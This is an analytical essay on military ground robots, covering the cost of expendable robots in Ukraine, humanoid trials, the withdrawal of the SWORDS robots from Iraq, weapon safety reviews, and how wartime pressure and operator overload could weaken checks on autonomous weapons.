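A calculation shows why even a very unreliable robot can be worth using. Suppose that each trip independently delivers its load with probability *p*, and let *E* be the average number of trips per delivery. The crew always sends a robot at least once. With probability 1 − *p* that first trip fails and they have to start again, so *E* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*E*, which gives *E* = 1/*p*.

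If *p* = 0.2, which matches Webster's remark that robots fail to arrive four times in five, one delivery needs five trips on average. A realistic price for a robot is $15,000. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine is first country to fund combat humanoid robots* reports that the 1,028 robots Ukrainian forces had received through the DOT-Chain marketplace by mid-2026 cost $11.7 million, or about $11,400 each. Small Wars Journal gives a range of $10,000 to $30,000 for an armed robot. At $15,000 each, if every trip destroyed the robot, including the successful trip, a delivery would cost $75,000 in robots on average. The true cost would be lower because some robots come back.

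Suppose instead that four soldiers carry the load and always deliver it, and that each has a probability *q* of dying on the way. The expected number of deaths is 4*q*.

| Risk to each soldier (*q*) | Expected deaths in a party of four | Robot cost per death avoided, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04 | $1,875,000 |
| 5% | 0.2 | $375,000 |
| 10% | 0.4 | $187,500 |
| 25% | 1 | $75,000 |

An army willing to spend $1 million to prevent one death should send the robot whenever *q* is above about 1.9%. On a route where drones stop most robots, the risk to four people on foot is probably well above that. But the robot's failure rate on a route can be much higher than *q*, because mud and overheating electronics stop robots without killing anyone who walks the same track.

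The table can also be used to check a claim by President Zelensky. 404 Media reports that he counted 22,000 robot missions over three months as lives saved "more than 22,000 times". If each mission replaced four soldiers, that would be right only if each soldier had faced a 25% chance of death on every trip. At 5%, the missions would have saved about 4,400 lives, which is still a large number. Both figures assume that soldiers would otherwise have made every trip.

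The table leaves out the risk to the soldiers who unload the robot within reach of enemy drones, and who do so again after each failure. If two soldiers each run a 0.5% risk of dying per launch, five launches result in 0.05 expected deaths, which is far below the 0.4 for a walking party at *q* = 10% but above the 0.04 at *q* = 1%. On a fairly quiet route, using an unreliable robot could therefore lead to more deaths than walking. With *p* = 0.8, expected deaths from the launches would fall to about 0.013, and the robot would again be the better choice.

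The calculation's weakest assumption is that each trip succeeds or fails independently. Russian pilots learn routes, so one failure makes the next more likely, and some routes are much worse than others. Suppose half of a brigade's positions lie on routes where *p* is 0.35 and half on routes where it is 0.05. The average is still 0.2, but a delivery takes about 2.9 trips to the easier positions and 20 to the harder ones. If each position needs the same number of deliveries, the average is 11.4 trips, and the maximum cost rises from $75,000 to about $171,000. Even with a constant *p* of 0.2, five trips in a row fail about a third of the time, and soldiers who need water may not be able to wait for a sixth.

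Even so, the argument for using robots on dangerous routes holds, because they are cheap compared with almost any value an army might put on a soldier's life. The number of robots, crews and hours of darkness available is more likely than cost to limit their use.

### The General Staff's 30 percent

Ukraine's General Staff used a model in 2024 to estimate that systematic use of ground robots could cut personnel losses in the units they support by up to 30%, Bidochko reports. This is the most-quoted figure for the effect on whole units.

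A model of this kind projects what would happen if its assumptions held, and is not a count of casualties before and after robots arrived. Such a count would hardly have been possible in 2024, because the Ukrainian government financed its first robot purchases only in November of that year. Bidochko gives neither the method nor the inputs, and "up to 30%" gives only the upper limit of the range.

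The figure is at least plausible. If 40% of a unit's losses happened on supply and evacuation trips, and robots prevented three-quarters of those losses, total losses would fall by 30%. If only 20% happened on such trips, even perfect robots could cut the total by at most 20%. The reduction therefore depends heavily on the share of losses that happen on these trips, which an army at war has good reason to keep secret.

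Testing whether robots spare soldiers would require comparing losses in similar units with and without them. This would be hard to do well because the brigades that adopted robots first also tend to have more money, better drone crews and more capable officers, so they might lose fewer soldiers even without robots.

Brigadier General Andriy Biletskyi, who commands the 3rd Army Corps, has argued that units actively using ground robots could need up to 30% fewer front-line infantry by the end of 2026, and eventually up to 80% fewer, according to the Lowy Institute. His 30% differs from the model's because he was forecasting how many soldiers a unit needs, while the General Staff was estimating how many it loses.

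Bidochko thinks the General Staff's result is specific to Ukraine's war, where an army short of soldiers repeatedly supplies fairly fixed positions along watched routes. An army fighting far from home would also have to transport the spare parts, mechanics and communications equipment that keep the robots running. If it had only 50 robots and the next shipment was a month away, it could not keep losing five per delivery, however little each one cost.

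### When the robot carries a patient

The trade-off changes when the robot carries a wounded soldier, because a failed trip can mean losing the patient as well as the machine. Small Wars Journal reports that units therefore try to give evacuation robots several independent communications links, though the extra equipment makes the robots considerably more expensive.

The trips out and back in an evacuation carry different risks. The robot travels out empty, so the calculation for supply runs applies, except that each failure makes the patient wait longer. If a crew can make one attempt a night and *p* is 0.2, the robot will reach the patient on the fifth night on average. Colonel Kostiantyn Humeniuk, chief surgeon of Ukraine's Medical Forces, says the army has lost the "golden hour", when treatment is most likely to save a badly injured person. Douglas Davis, an American radiologist who often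 volunteers in Ukraine, says many of the wounded lost limbs mainly because delayed evacuation left tourniquets on too long.

On the way back, a robot failure can kill the patient. Suppose the robot has an 80% chance of completing the return journey and the patient dies if it fails. Four stretcher-bearers could make the same journey instead, but they and the patient would each face a 10% risk of death. The expected number of deaths is 0.5 with the stretcher party and 0.2 with the robot, so the robot is better for the army as a whole, but it doubles the patient's risk of dying from 10% to 20%. A commander might reasonably still choose the robot, but can't justify it as the safest option for everyone involved.

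Humeniuk says that evacuating the wounded in any kind of armoured vehicle has become practically impossible. If a stretcher party can't get through either, as is often the case, the patient's only alternative to an unreliable robot is to stay where he is. The case for accepting such a robot is strongest in that situation, which the soldier in Operation GVER faced. The robot's armoured capsule also mattered, because it let him survive a hit on the machine.

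### People outside the calculation

Both calculations count only the army's own soldiers. Leaving out everyone else matters little for an unarmed supply robot, but much more for one that carries explosives or a gun.

In January 2026 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade showed a robot carrying 12 anti-tank mines to a building where Russian troops were sheltering. If such a robot broke down on the way, it could leave the mines on a road, where they would endanger bystanders. Sending a replacement robot could double the danger.

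The expendability argument has the same gap when the robot carries a gun. In August 2024, Ukrainian special forces crossed the Black Sea to raid the Kinburn Spit, a strip of coast that Russia occupied. When Ukraine returned in July 2026, an uncrewed boat landed a ground robot with a machine gun and AI-assisted targeting, and the robot engaged targets. No Ukrainian soldier had to cross the water, so the argument applies fully to the Ukrainian side. It gives no reason to accept a higher risk that the gun will hit a civilian or a surrendering soldier, because those people gain nothing from the attacker's lower casualties. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) makes a similar distinction on military grounds, finding that the benefits of ground robots outweigh the drawbacks in support roles but less clearly in infantry combat.

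### Armies as early buyers

Some people extend the expendability argument to predict that armies will buy new kinds of robot, including humanoids, before households do, because robots must meet consumer safety standards in homes but not on battlefields. The obvious company to test this against is Foundation Future Industries, a San Francisco start-up that makes a humanoid called Phantom for industrial and military use. Campbell (2026) reports in *March of the Machines* that the company's co-founder Mike LeBlanc, a former US Marine, sees "a moral imperative to put these robots into war instead of soldiers".

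Foundation's chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, puts industry and defence ahead of homes. Pathak told Asplund in the interview *Sankaet Pathak, CEO of Foundation, on why humanoids win in robotics* that a home robot "has to be extremely safe" and has to cope with a different layout in every house. But Pathak did not mention certification, and the main reason given for starting with industry was that falling birth rates leave about thirty years to automate physical labour. Sacra, an investment-research firm, gives a commercial reason in its note *Robots Train in Factories First*. Factories and military programmes can pay for a robot that still needs human help, because a remote operator can step in when it gets stuck.

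These reasons support a weaker prediction, that homes will come last. They don't show that armies will come before factories, and Foundation planned to send its first fleet to a car manufacturer. Factories also have safety requirements, and McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* calls for clear certification pathways and standard tests before humanoids can spread. If certification were the main obstacle, Foundation would probably have started with the army, which could waive it.

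The trials in Ukraine point to another obstacle, the robots' limited hardware. Foundation sent two Phantom MK-1 robots there in early 2026, mainly for supply tasks in dangerous areas. Pathak said the tests showed the robots could make supply pickups that currently expose soldiers to danger. But The Next Web reported that each robot could carry only about 20 kilograms and lacked waterproofing and sufficient battery life. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Testing Shows Limited Suitability of Phantom MK-1 Humanoid Robots* likewise reports that the robots have potential but face limits in real deployment.

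Humanoids also compare poorly with tracked robots on price. Foundation is aiming for less than $20,000 per humanoid, according to a BBC report reprinted by Hiru News. At $20,000, the MK-1 would cost $1,000 for each kilogram it could carry. An $11,400 ground robot with a typical load of 200 to 300 kilograms costs roughly $40 to $60 per kilogram. A humanoid's shape could still make it useful on stairs or in narrow corridors. But it is too expensive to risk losing while crossing a muddy field under drones, and its abilities there are too limited to justify protecting it.

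Ukraine is nevertheless paying to develop its own military humanoids through a Brave1 grant competition, which Euromaidan Press describes as the first state programme of its kind. Gwara Media reports that Brave1's head, Andrii Hrytseniuk, told Militarnyi the main aim was to get as many robots as possible to the front and reduce the risk to soldiers. The grants let developers start with simple platforms and improve them, without committing the army to buying anything. None of the 67 new ground-robot models that the defence ministry approved for military use in the first half of 2026 walked on two legs.

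The headline of Euronews' *When will humanoid robots go to war?* (2026) gives 2027 as the earliest date. However, according to Politis' *Humanoid Combat Robots Could Deploy as Soon as 2027*, Pathak expected only to begin testing ways to arm the robots that year. Foundation has since introduced the Phantom MK2, which can carry up to 91 kilograms and has protection against rain and dust. InternetUA's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* (2026) ("Trials in Ukraine helped improve the Phantom MK2") reports that the field tests also showed a need for stronger joints, longer running time and the ability to get up after a fall.

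Armies are already buying cheap tracked robots by the thousands, but so far their spending on humanoids has mostly funded research and trials. Foundation has $24 million in Pentagon contracts and plans to begin producing the MK2 in early 2027. In late October 2026 it ran short of cash and paid its employees late. It is still unclear whether the research contracts will lead to large orders.

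## The case that armies will insist on reliable weapons

The argument for expendable robots works best for machines that fail by stopping, like a supply robot stuck in mud. A robot with a machine gun can also fail by pointing the gun at the soldiers beside it. Armies therefore have selfish reasons to demand reliable weapons, whatever regulators or campaigners want.

### What an unreliable weapon costs its own side

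Suppose infantry must cross a field while an armed robot gives covering fire. If the gun jams when the soldiers are halfway across, a replacement an hour later won't help them. The commander therefore needs enough robots in place at the start for at least one to work. If each robot works with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 99% sure of covering fire, the commander needs three robots when *p* is 0.8 and 21 when *p* is 0.2. A unit can spread five supply runs over several nights, but few units could bring 21 armed robots to one field at the same time without the enemy noticing.

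An armed robot can also hurt its own side if its gun swings the wrong way or its software mistakes a friendly soldier for a target. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety*, Hall (2017) warns that an enemy could also take control of an autonomous weapon through a cyberattack. Hall, a retired US Air Force colonel, was an autonomy analyst for the Joint Staff, which advises the heads of the US armed forces. Hall argues that the record of automatic defences such as Phalanx, a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, shows a need for safeguards against killing friendly troops and civilians.

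Hall's main point about self-interest is that soldiers will not use a weapon if they doubt it will do what it should, when it should. Officials can waive a test, but they will find it much harder to make a platoon advance in front of a gun it distrusts. An army that buys unreliable weapons may therefore get very little for its money.

Soldiers' trust is a crude measure of reliability, though, because it depends on the failures they see or hear about. They can lose trust in a reliable machine after one alarming but harmless fault, or become too confident in an unreliable one after a month without trouble.

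### SWORDS in Iraq

The US Army's first armed ground robots in a war zone are the best-known example of weapons that went unused because an army did not trust them. SWORDS (Special Weapons Observation Remote reconnaissance Direct action System) was a tracked bomb-disposal robot with a machine gun on top. A soldier drove it and fired the gun by remote control, usually from a few hundred metres away. The robot did not select targets, so the Army worried that it might not respond correctly to its operator's commands.

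In early 2005 the Army was preparing to send 18 SWORDS robots to Iraq that spring, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Army's Latest Recruits for Iraq*. The Army sent none that year. The robots sometimes spun out of control, according to lemonodor's blog post *SWORDS* (2007), and engineers reworked them for safety.

*Special Weapons Observation Remote reconnaissance Direct action System (SWORDS)* (Dean and Zecca, 2006) presents test results for the SWORDS robot. Dean managed the programme for the maker, Foster-Miller, and Zecca was the Army's project officer. The Army required 300 hours of reliability, and the two robots listed reached 584 and 527. They passed in heat, cold and dust, but radio interference and loss of video caused problems. The Army also asked for safety changes. Engineers disabled firing on the move, because the gun mount was not stabilised, and added a fixed sequence for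 arming and firing. They also made sure the operator would know when the link was weak, and fitted a switch to shut down a robot that went out of useful range.

Those test hours were enough to show that SWORDS was durable, but far too few to show that its gun was safe to stand beside. Even if neither robot had made an uncommanded movement in their combined 1,111 hours, the true rate could still have been as high as about one every 370 hours, at 95% confidence and assuming a constant rate. The Army wanted 80 more robots. If each ran for four hours a day, the fleet could have made nearly one uncommanded movement a day.

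Three armed robots finally went to Iraq in the summer of 2007. In April 2008, Popular Mechanics wrote that the Army had withdrawn them almost immediately because a gun had started moving without a command. The Register's *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades* (2008) turned this into a joke about a robot rebellion, and versions of that story have circulated ever since.

SWORDS was not withdrawn. Danger Room's *Armed Robots Still in Iraq, But Grounded (Updated)* (2008) quotes Kevin Fahey, the Army official whose remarks had started the story, as saying the robot was "still deployed." Foster-Miller's spokesperson, Cynthia Black, called the story "an urban legend" but acknowledged three uncommanded movements, all before the robot's safety certification in 2006. A loose wire caused one and a broken solder joint another. In the third, testers left a robot running on a 45-degree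 slope for two and a half hours until its motor overheated and shut down, and it slid back down the hill. The company then duplicated the wiring on every circuit and double-soldered the joints.

The accounts conflict on what moved and when. In *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight*, Magnuson reported that Fahey told a robotics conference that the turret had moved without a command and that "everybody lost confidence in it". Almost a decade later, in *Unpacking the idea of armed ground robots*, Magnuson wrote that the chassis had moved, during a demonstration for senior officers shortly before deployment. Black's list doesn't resolve the conflict, because it places the faults earlier and doesn't specify which part moved in two of the three cases. But Fahey said clearly that no gun had fired by itself, and none of these accounts mentions an injury.

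In Iraq the Army kept the armed robots behind sandbags in fixed positions. Robert Quinn, a Foster-Miller vice president, told Magnuson that safety concerns made senior leaders uncomfortable about sending them on combat missions. If a mobile weapon could not move, Quinn asked, "why not just put it on a tripod?" *Pandora's Box* (Shay, 2010) quotes the Army's robotics project office as saying that soldiers had used the robots for surveillance and guard duty but had not fired their guns in combat. By then the US had more than 5,000 unarmed robots in Iraq, according to *Armed Robotic Systems Emergence* (Bunker, Strategic Studies Institute, 2017).

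Distrust may have been only one of the reasons the project ended. The Army never built the 80 additional robots, and in August 2007 a spokesman blamed limited funding, according to *Rifle Robots Rigged and Ready* (2007). Bunker thinks the Pentagon's emerging policy concerns about armed robots may also have contributed. These explanations are compatible, because officers are unlikely to push for funding for a weapon they don't want to use.

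SWORDS is still good evidence that an army can be cautious in the middle of a war. Gunshot wounds were then the second most common cause of US battlefield casualties, after improvised bombs, so a robot that could go round a corner ahead of soldiers had an obvious use. But commanders refused to let it roam after faults that had apparently hurt nobody. One reason Fahey gave was that a serious accident could stop the Army from fielding an armed robot for 10 to 20 years.

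The SWORDS case is a weaker guide to what a more desperate army would do. The US had other ways to fight in Iraq, and only three robots were at stake. Fahey also said the Army developed SWORDS in response to an urgent request, which sped up the work at the expense of thorough engineering. Distrust of the robots limited the consequences only after wartime urgency had weakened the engineering.

Distrust also made it harder to find out whether the repaired robot was any good. Quinn called this a "chicken or the egg" problem, since soldiers couldn't work out tactics for armed robots until they had enough of them to train with. A formal safety review should work better than distrust, because it can approve a weapon as well as block it.

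### Hall's case for existing safety reviews

Hall argues that existing US reviews could cover autonomous weapons "with minor modification". The main review procedure in 2017 was the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), which the US military used to decide what new weapons it needed.

In Hall's account, the organisation that wants an autonomous weapon first weighs its hazards against its benefits and checks the planned use against policy and law. A joint safety review then covers the weapon's storage, handling, transport and use. This review is compulsory for any munition or associated system that the US services could use in joint operations, whether or not it is autonomous. Officials set measurable thresholds for the weapon's performance, including safety. If the weapon misses a safety threshold, they can withdraw approval of the requirement or reconsider the programme.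 The initial safety work should be complete before full engineering development begins. Pentagon lawyers carry out a separate legal review, and a military standard governs who may accept the remaining risks.

This is a serious answer to the prediction that armies will have no standard at all, but it depends on officials being able to express safety as a number and test for it in reasonable time. Hall admits that operators find it increasingly hard to predict how an autonomous system will perform against an enemy who adapts. The article's sample thresholds avoid this difficulty because they cover such things as passing on tracking data within two minutes, and none limits how often the weapon may attack the wrong target.

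Hall also expected autonomous systems to develop deliberately and in small steps, with "genuine autonomy" in weapons remaining rare for the foreseeable future. A review board can examine a few such weapons closely, but it would have much more trouble with dozens of designs whose makers change the software every few weeks.

The last assumption was that the JCIDS procedure would survive, but it has not. In November 2025 the Office of the Secretary of War, in *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), ordered the military to start dismantling it and made each service responsible for its own requirements. The order banned new review layers that might delay fielding, and told the services to remove reviews and certifications that added little value. It did not abolish the legal review or the joint weapon safety review, which has its own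 Pentagon instruction. But it ended the system that, in Hall's account, made safety thresholds a condition for a programme to continue. If armies really do have selfish reasons to want reliable weapons, the services may rebuild those checks themselves, although under the order they are meant to judge their work by whether it speeds up delivery.

### Wood's argument about what to measure

Nathan Wood's *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* challenges the idea that a weapon has a single level of reliability that a review can measure. Wood is replying to critics such as Human Rights Watch and the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who doubt that autonomous weapons can tell active soldiers from civilians or from soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.

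The critics' argument is based on the principle of distinction, which allows attacks only on legitimate military targets. Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, bans indiscriminate attacks, including those with weapons that an army cannot direct at a specific military objective. The critics reason that nobody can direct a sufficiently unreliable autonomous weapon at such an objective, so using one is wrong.

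Wood begins with a much simpler example, how often a rifle jams. A rifle that almost never jams in a laboratory may jam more often in a forest, even more often in a swamp, and most often in a sandy desert. The rate can change within an hour if a sandstorm hits.

A weapon's reliability also depends on its user. Nobody can call a weapon reliable in a situation without being able to predict what it will do there, and some people predict better than others. A dog's owner, for example, can often foresee behaviour that would surprise a stranger. The user's skill also affects how well the weapon performs, since a trained marine keeps sand out of the rifle.

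Wood then separates unreliability from what he calls "predictable misbehavior". An anti-radiation missile generally homes in on the strongest radio source in its search area, and usually cannot distinguish a military radar from a civilian transmitter. If someone fires it where both are operating and it hits the civilian one, the missile has worked as designed, and Wood blames the people who used it in the wrong place.

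Finally, an autonomous weapon depends on a crew to maintain it, load it, fix its software and respond to jamming, and the crew's training affects how it performs. Wood concludes that a weapon's reliability should be judged for a particular task, setting and team. The fair comparison is between people using autonomous weapons and people using conventional ones. On this view, poor reliability restricts where and how an army may use a weapon, but does not justify a verdict on all autonomous weapons.

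A hypothetical calculation supports much of this. Suppose targeting software correctly identifies 99% of enemy soldiers but mistakes 2% of civilians for soldiers, and attacks everyone it identifies as a soldier. At a forward position with 99 soldiers and one civilian, about one attack in 4,900 would hit a civilian. In a village with five soldiers and 95 civilians, the same software with the same error rates would hit a civilian in more than a quarter of its attacks.

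### Whether Wood answers the critics

Wood refutes the claim that unreliability rules out every use of every autonomous weapon. Critics would have to show that no combination of task, setting and crew makes such a weapon reliable enough, and one that attacks only ships far out at sea might be. But he does not show that a machine can recognise a civilian in a village. A skilled crew can keep the weapon out of the village, but once it is operating there without supervision, they can't make up for what its software fails to recognise.

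As an example of an acceptable use, Wood suggests that an army might send a fully autonomous system to clear an enemy trench, within a fixed area and time, with nobody supervising each attack. He argues that this is no worse than shelling the trench, since gunners don't make a fresh judgement before every shell either. But gunners several kilometres away usually can't see a soldier raise his hands. A robot in the trench may have him on camera, and critics doubt that it can recognise surrender. Choosing a purely military site removes most of the risk to civilians but leaves the risk to people who have stopped fighting.

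Armies would also have trouble learning from such mistakes, because the feedback that pushes them to fix jams and stray turrets is much weaker when software fails to tell civilians from fighters. A soldier knows at once when a rifle jams, but if software identifies a farmer as a fighter and the gun hits him, the machine appears to have worked, and the crew may record a success.

Wood's argument also makes the army's job harder. If reliability depends on the setting and the crew, passing a test on one range is weak evidence that a weapon will work on a different front or with a newly trained unit. Ukrainian supply robots that do well in trials can similarly fail on their first real mission. An army that accepted Wood's argument would have to test its weapons more often and forbid their use in settings where it had no evidence of their reliability.

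### Whom the incentives protect

The main objection to relying on an army's self-interest is that it mostly protects the army's own mission and troops. With SWORDS, for example, commanders reportedly worried about the robot moving without orders near their own soldiers. By contrast, a British robotics professor quoted in Scientific American's *Robotics Prof Sees Threat in Military Robots* warned that armed robots could endanger civilians.

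Hall's review has a similar bias. Hall names three performance requirements as mandatory for the safety of autonomous weapons. They cover protecting "friendly personnel, military and civilian" from hostile action, the system's own survival, and its connection to military networks. None of the three directly limits harm to civilians on the other side, although Hall calls elsewhere for safeguards against civilian casualties.

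More accurate software would not remove this bias, because somebody still has to decide how sure the weapon must be before it fires. Let *P* be the probability that a person is an enemy fighter, *f* how bad the army considers sparing a fighter by mistake, and *c* how bad it considers killing a civilian. By the army's own weighting, firing is the better choice whenever *P* is greater than *c*/(*c* + *f*). If the army treats a civilian death as ten times worse than sparing a fighter, the weapon should fire only above 91% certainty. If it treats a civilian death as a tenth as bad, the threshold falls to 9%. An army could honestly describe its weapon as reliable at either threshold. An army that cared only about its own soldiers would set the threshold close to zero.

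The laws of war are meant to stop armies from choosing these values freely. Protocol I bans indiscriminate attacks even when they would save the attacker's soldiers, and it requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. An army can't satisfy these rules by showing that the gun never jams or turns on its own crew. But the rules don't set a numerical error rate, and the state that wants the weapon does the check itself. Hall also warns that some adversaries may ignore legal limits, and that countries that risk fewer of their own soldiers may become more willing to use lethal force.

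Civilian deaths can also do political damage, which in some wars gives an army a selfish reason to avoid them. Shay, then a US Army lieutenant colonel, argued in 2010 that commanders should not use armed ground robots in Iraq or Afghanistan, partly because the robots would make violations of the laws of war more likely and undermine the campaign against the insurgents. An army that needs local support has reason to take such a warning seriously. So does Ukraine, which is fighting among its own citizens and depends on foreign governments for weapons and money.

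The political damage is smaller for an army that doesn't need local support, or whose government controls the news at home. It also depends on people finding out what happened. Along much of the Ukrainian front, few outsiders can reach the place where a robot fired, and the best record may be the robot's own video, which belongs to the unit that sent the robot.

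## The case that wartime pressure will weaken safety checks

Commanders who want reliable weapons can still have good reason to cut a safety test short during a war. Suppose a new armed robot has a 20% chance of containing a flaw that would eventually kill 100 of the army's own soldiers, and a six-month trial would find the flaw. The trial then saves 20 soldiers on average. If the robot would save two soldiers a month at the front, the delay leads to 12 more deaths, so the trial is worth it. If heavier fighting raises that to ten a month, the delay leads to 60 more deaths, and a commander who cares only about soldiers should skip the trial, even though the robot is no safer than before.

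### An enemy who fields first

Waiting hurts an army even more when its rival is making progress. Suppose two armies can each either test an autonomous weapon fully or rush it to the front. An army that rushes while its enemy tests gains an advantage of *A*, and the enemy loses the same amount. If both rush, the advantages cancel out. Rushing also adds expected losses of *F* from weapons that fail. The table shows the result for one army.

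| | Enemy tests | Enemy rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Army tests | 0 | −*A* |
| Army rushes | *A* − *F* | −*F* |

Whenever *A* is greater than *F*, rushing is better for the army whatever the enemy does. The enemy can reason the same way, so both rush, and each ends up worse off by *F* than if both had tested. Both armies might prefer an agreement to test, but neither can easily check the software in the other's robots. *A* and *F* are also guesses, and an officer who has just lost a position to a new enemy weapon is likely to guess high for *A*.

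Grey and Segerie (2025) write in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that, for AI in general, races create pressure to deploy systems before adequate safety testing. In August 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, head of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), said a race toward greater autonomy in weapons was "already well underway" (ABC News, *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*). Such a race creates the conditions in which armies will skip tests, according to the predictions in the table, but it doesn't prove that any army has skipped one.

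### When human control becomes expensive

Jamming gives an army a reason to let software fire a robot's weapons as well as drive it. Paul Scharre, then a senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, notes in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) that autonomous weapons could still defend themselves or attack newly found targets when communications fail. But if a robot switches to autonomous fire when the link drops, the operator cannot intervene to stop it.

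A shortage of operators would push armies in the same direction. If each robot needs its own operator, keeping 50 armed robots on guard around the clock takes 150 operators working eight-hour shifts. Factories can probably increase robot production faster than schools can train operators, especially in Ukraine, where experienced instructors are scarce.

The obvious remedy is for one operator to supervise several robots and approve each attack, but the wait for approval grows quickly as robots are added. Suppose each robot asks for a decision every ten minutes and each decision takes one minute, on average. If requests arrive at random and decision times vary widely, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of *n*/(10 − *n*) minutes before the operator looks at a request, where *n* is the number of robots. The wait is one minute with five robots and nine minutes with nine, and with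 ten the queue grows without limit. Few enemy soldiers will stay in view for nine minutes, so the army has to find more operators, use fewer robots or let the software fire without approval.

An overloaded operator may also start approving everything. In his account of human control, Scharre assumes that operators have enough information for a real decision, "not merely pro forma approval". If they approve every request without looking, the weapon still counts as semi-autonomous, but the army has weakened a safety check without changing any rule. This part of the case relies more on arithmetic than on documented examples.

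### A hunter-killer in under a week

Purchasing officials add to the pressure when their superiors judge them by speed, as the Pentagon's November 2025 order on weapon requirements encourages. A weapon can now be assembled quickly. In June 2026, Defence Blog's *Six companies built an autonomous hunter-killer robot in under a week* described how the companies combined their products into a pair of ground robots that shoot down drones at a US Army event called Operation Jailbreak.

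The first vehicle, the Hunter, carries a Leonardo DRS radar that detects and tracks drones. It passes the data to the Killer, which carries a Bullfrog gun from Allen Control Systems. AZAK supplied both wheeled vehicles, HavocAI supplied the self-driving software, and Picogrid supplied the software that connected the data flows. Anduril's Lattice, a command-and-control program, assigned the tasks. The companies then demonstrated the pair to the Secretary of the Army.

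Defence Blog describes the system as able to engage drones without a human operator in the targeting loop. If so, it is an autonomous weapon by the US definition. But one trade-press article is weak evidence, and the Army could presumably configure similar hardware to wait for an operator's approval.

The article doesn't report how many drones were engaged, hit or missed. It also says the event did not address the qualification testing, reliability validation and cybersecurity certification that a weapon in service must go through. The public therefore has no evidence of how the pair behaves when a friendly drone flies over, or when the link between the vehicles drops after the Hunter has passed on a target. Both situations would matter on a front like Ukraine's, where crews send drones ahead of their own robots.

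Fast integration makes such tests more important. Scharre distinguishes a broken part from a system failure, in which parts interact in a way nobody expected. Six components can interact in 15 different pairs, and these components did not have to be designed for each other. The combination could fail even if each component passed its own tests.

Operation Jailbreak was a demonstration, not a decision to field a weapon, so it does not show that the Army skipped a check. If integration takes a week instead of a year, the Army could spend the time saved on testing. But an official who has shown the Secretary of the Army a working machine may find it hard to explain why soldiers must wait two years for it.

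### Damage before a person regains control

The consequences of weakening a safety check depend on what a failing weapon does. Scharre sets aside law and ethics, assumes that an autonomous weapon works properly under most conditions, and asks how much damage it could do when it fails, before a person can correct it. Scharre calls this "damage potential", and it depends on the weapon's explosive power or firepower, the kind of target, the speed of attacks, the ammunition carried, the area within reach and the time a person needs to regain control.

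Scharre compares four anti-radar weapons that could all use the same targeting software. An American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen, so a software fault has little time or space to cause harm. The Israeli Harpy searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours, which gives it more chances to find a wrong target, but it can destroy only one. The other two weapons are hypothetical drones that carry several missiles. One must ask an operator before each launch, so the operator could stop it after the first mistake, while the other chooses targets by itself and could keep attacking wrong ones until it ran out of missiles.

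Human control doesn't prevent every mistake. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. In one case, the system mistook a British Tornado for an incoming missile, and the equipment meant to identify it as friendly failed. In the other, interference created a false missile track. The crew brought the battery to "ready" without realising that in automatic mode this would make it fire, and its missile hit an American F-18.

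Those two aircraft accounted for 18% of the Patriots' 11 engagements. But with 60 batteries deployed and coalition aircraft flying 41,000 sorties, the Patriots may have had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error was likely to happen eventually. Scharre stresses that the crews could stop the batteries once they saw something was wrong. A fully autonomous Patriot could have repeated the Tornado mistake until it ran out of missiles.

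Identical software is also dangerous because a flaw in one copy is in every copy, whereas thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at the same time. Scharre cites eight F-22 fighters whose computers shut down when they crossed the International Date Line on their first deployment to the Pacific.

### One gun and fifty robots

Suppose a flaw in target-recognition software makes it classify friendly soldiers in wet ponchos as enemies. One remotely operated gun uses the software to highlight possible targets. On a rainy night the operator trusts a false alert and fires, then realises the mistake and stops after one wrong attack.

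Suppose that 50 robots run the same software and choose their own targets, and that each makes one wrong attack a minute and carries enough ammunition for 20 attacks. In general, if people need *t* minutes to stop *N* robots that each make *r* wrong attacks a minute, the robots will make *N* × *r* × *t* wrong attacks, unless they run out of ammunition first.

| Time to regain control | Wrong attacks by 50 robots, at most |
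|---|---|
| 1 minute | 50 |
| 10 minutes | 500 |
| Never, because of jamming | 1,000 |

These are upper limits, since the robots might run out of people to shoot at first.

The robots could be just as safe as human gunners on average and still be more dangerous to an army, because an army can survive mistakes spread over time more easily than the sudden loss of most of a battalion. Suppose 50 gunners each have an independent 1% chance of making one wrong attack on any night. Together they average one every two nights. If the conditions that trigger the software flaw occur on one night in 1,000, and people need ten minutes to stop the robots, the robots have the same average. But the chance that the gunners make ten or more wrong attacks in one night is less than one in ten billion, while the robots make as many as 500 in ten minutes about once every three years.

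The comparison slightly overstates the robots' disadvantage, because gunners who all rely on the same highlighting software would not make independent mistakes. The Patriot crews also trusted their machines too readily.

A trial would probably miss this flaw. If the trigger occurs on one night in 1,000, a 30-night trial has about a 3% chance of encountering it. Testing 50 robots on the same range would not raise that chance, because they would all have the same weather. A 95% chance would take about 3,000 nights. Testers can create unusual conditions deliberately, but they would have to think of wet ponchos first. Longer trials are therefore a weak defence against rare shared flaws, and an army could protect itself better by giving each robot less ammunition, confining it to a small area or deploying fewer robots with the same software.

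### What the Red Cross and treaty campaigners want

The ICRC also thinks that an arms race is speeding up the development and use of autonomous weapons, but it does not want to ban them all. Its *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) supports a two-tier treaty. States would prohibit weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and restrict the rest by type of target, area, duration, situation and scale. These restrictions can also reduce what Scharre calls damage potential.

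The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) comments on a draft text from the UN expert group on autonomous weapons. The ICRC supports the draft's requirements for testing in realistic and varied conditions, and for adequate predictability and reliability in how a weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets. It also asks for two additions.

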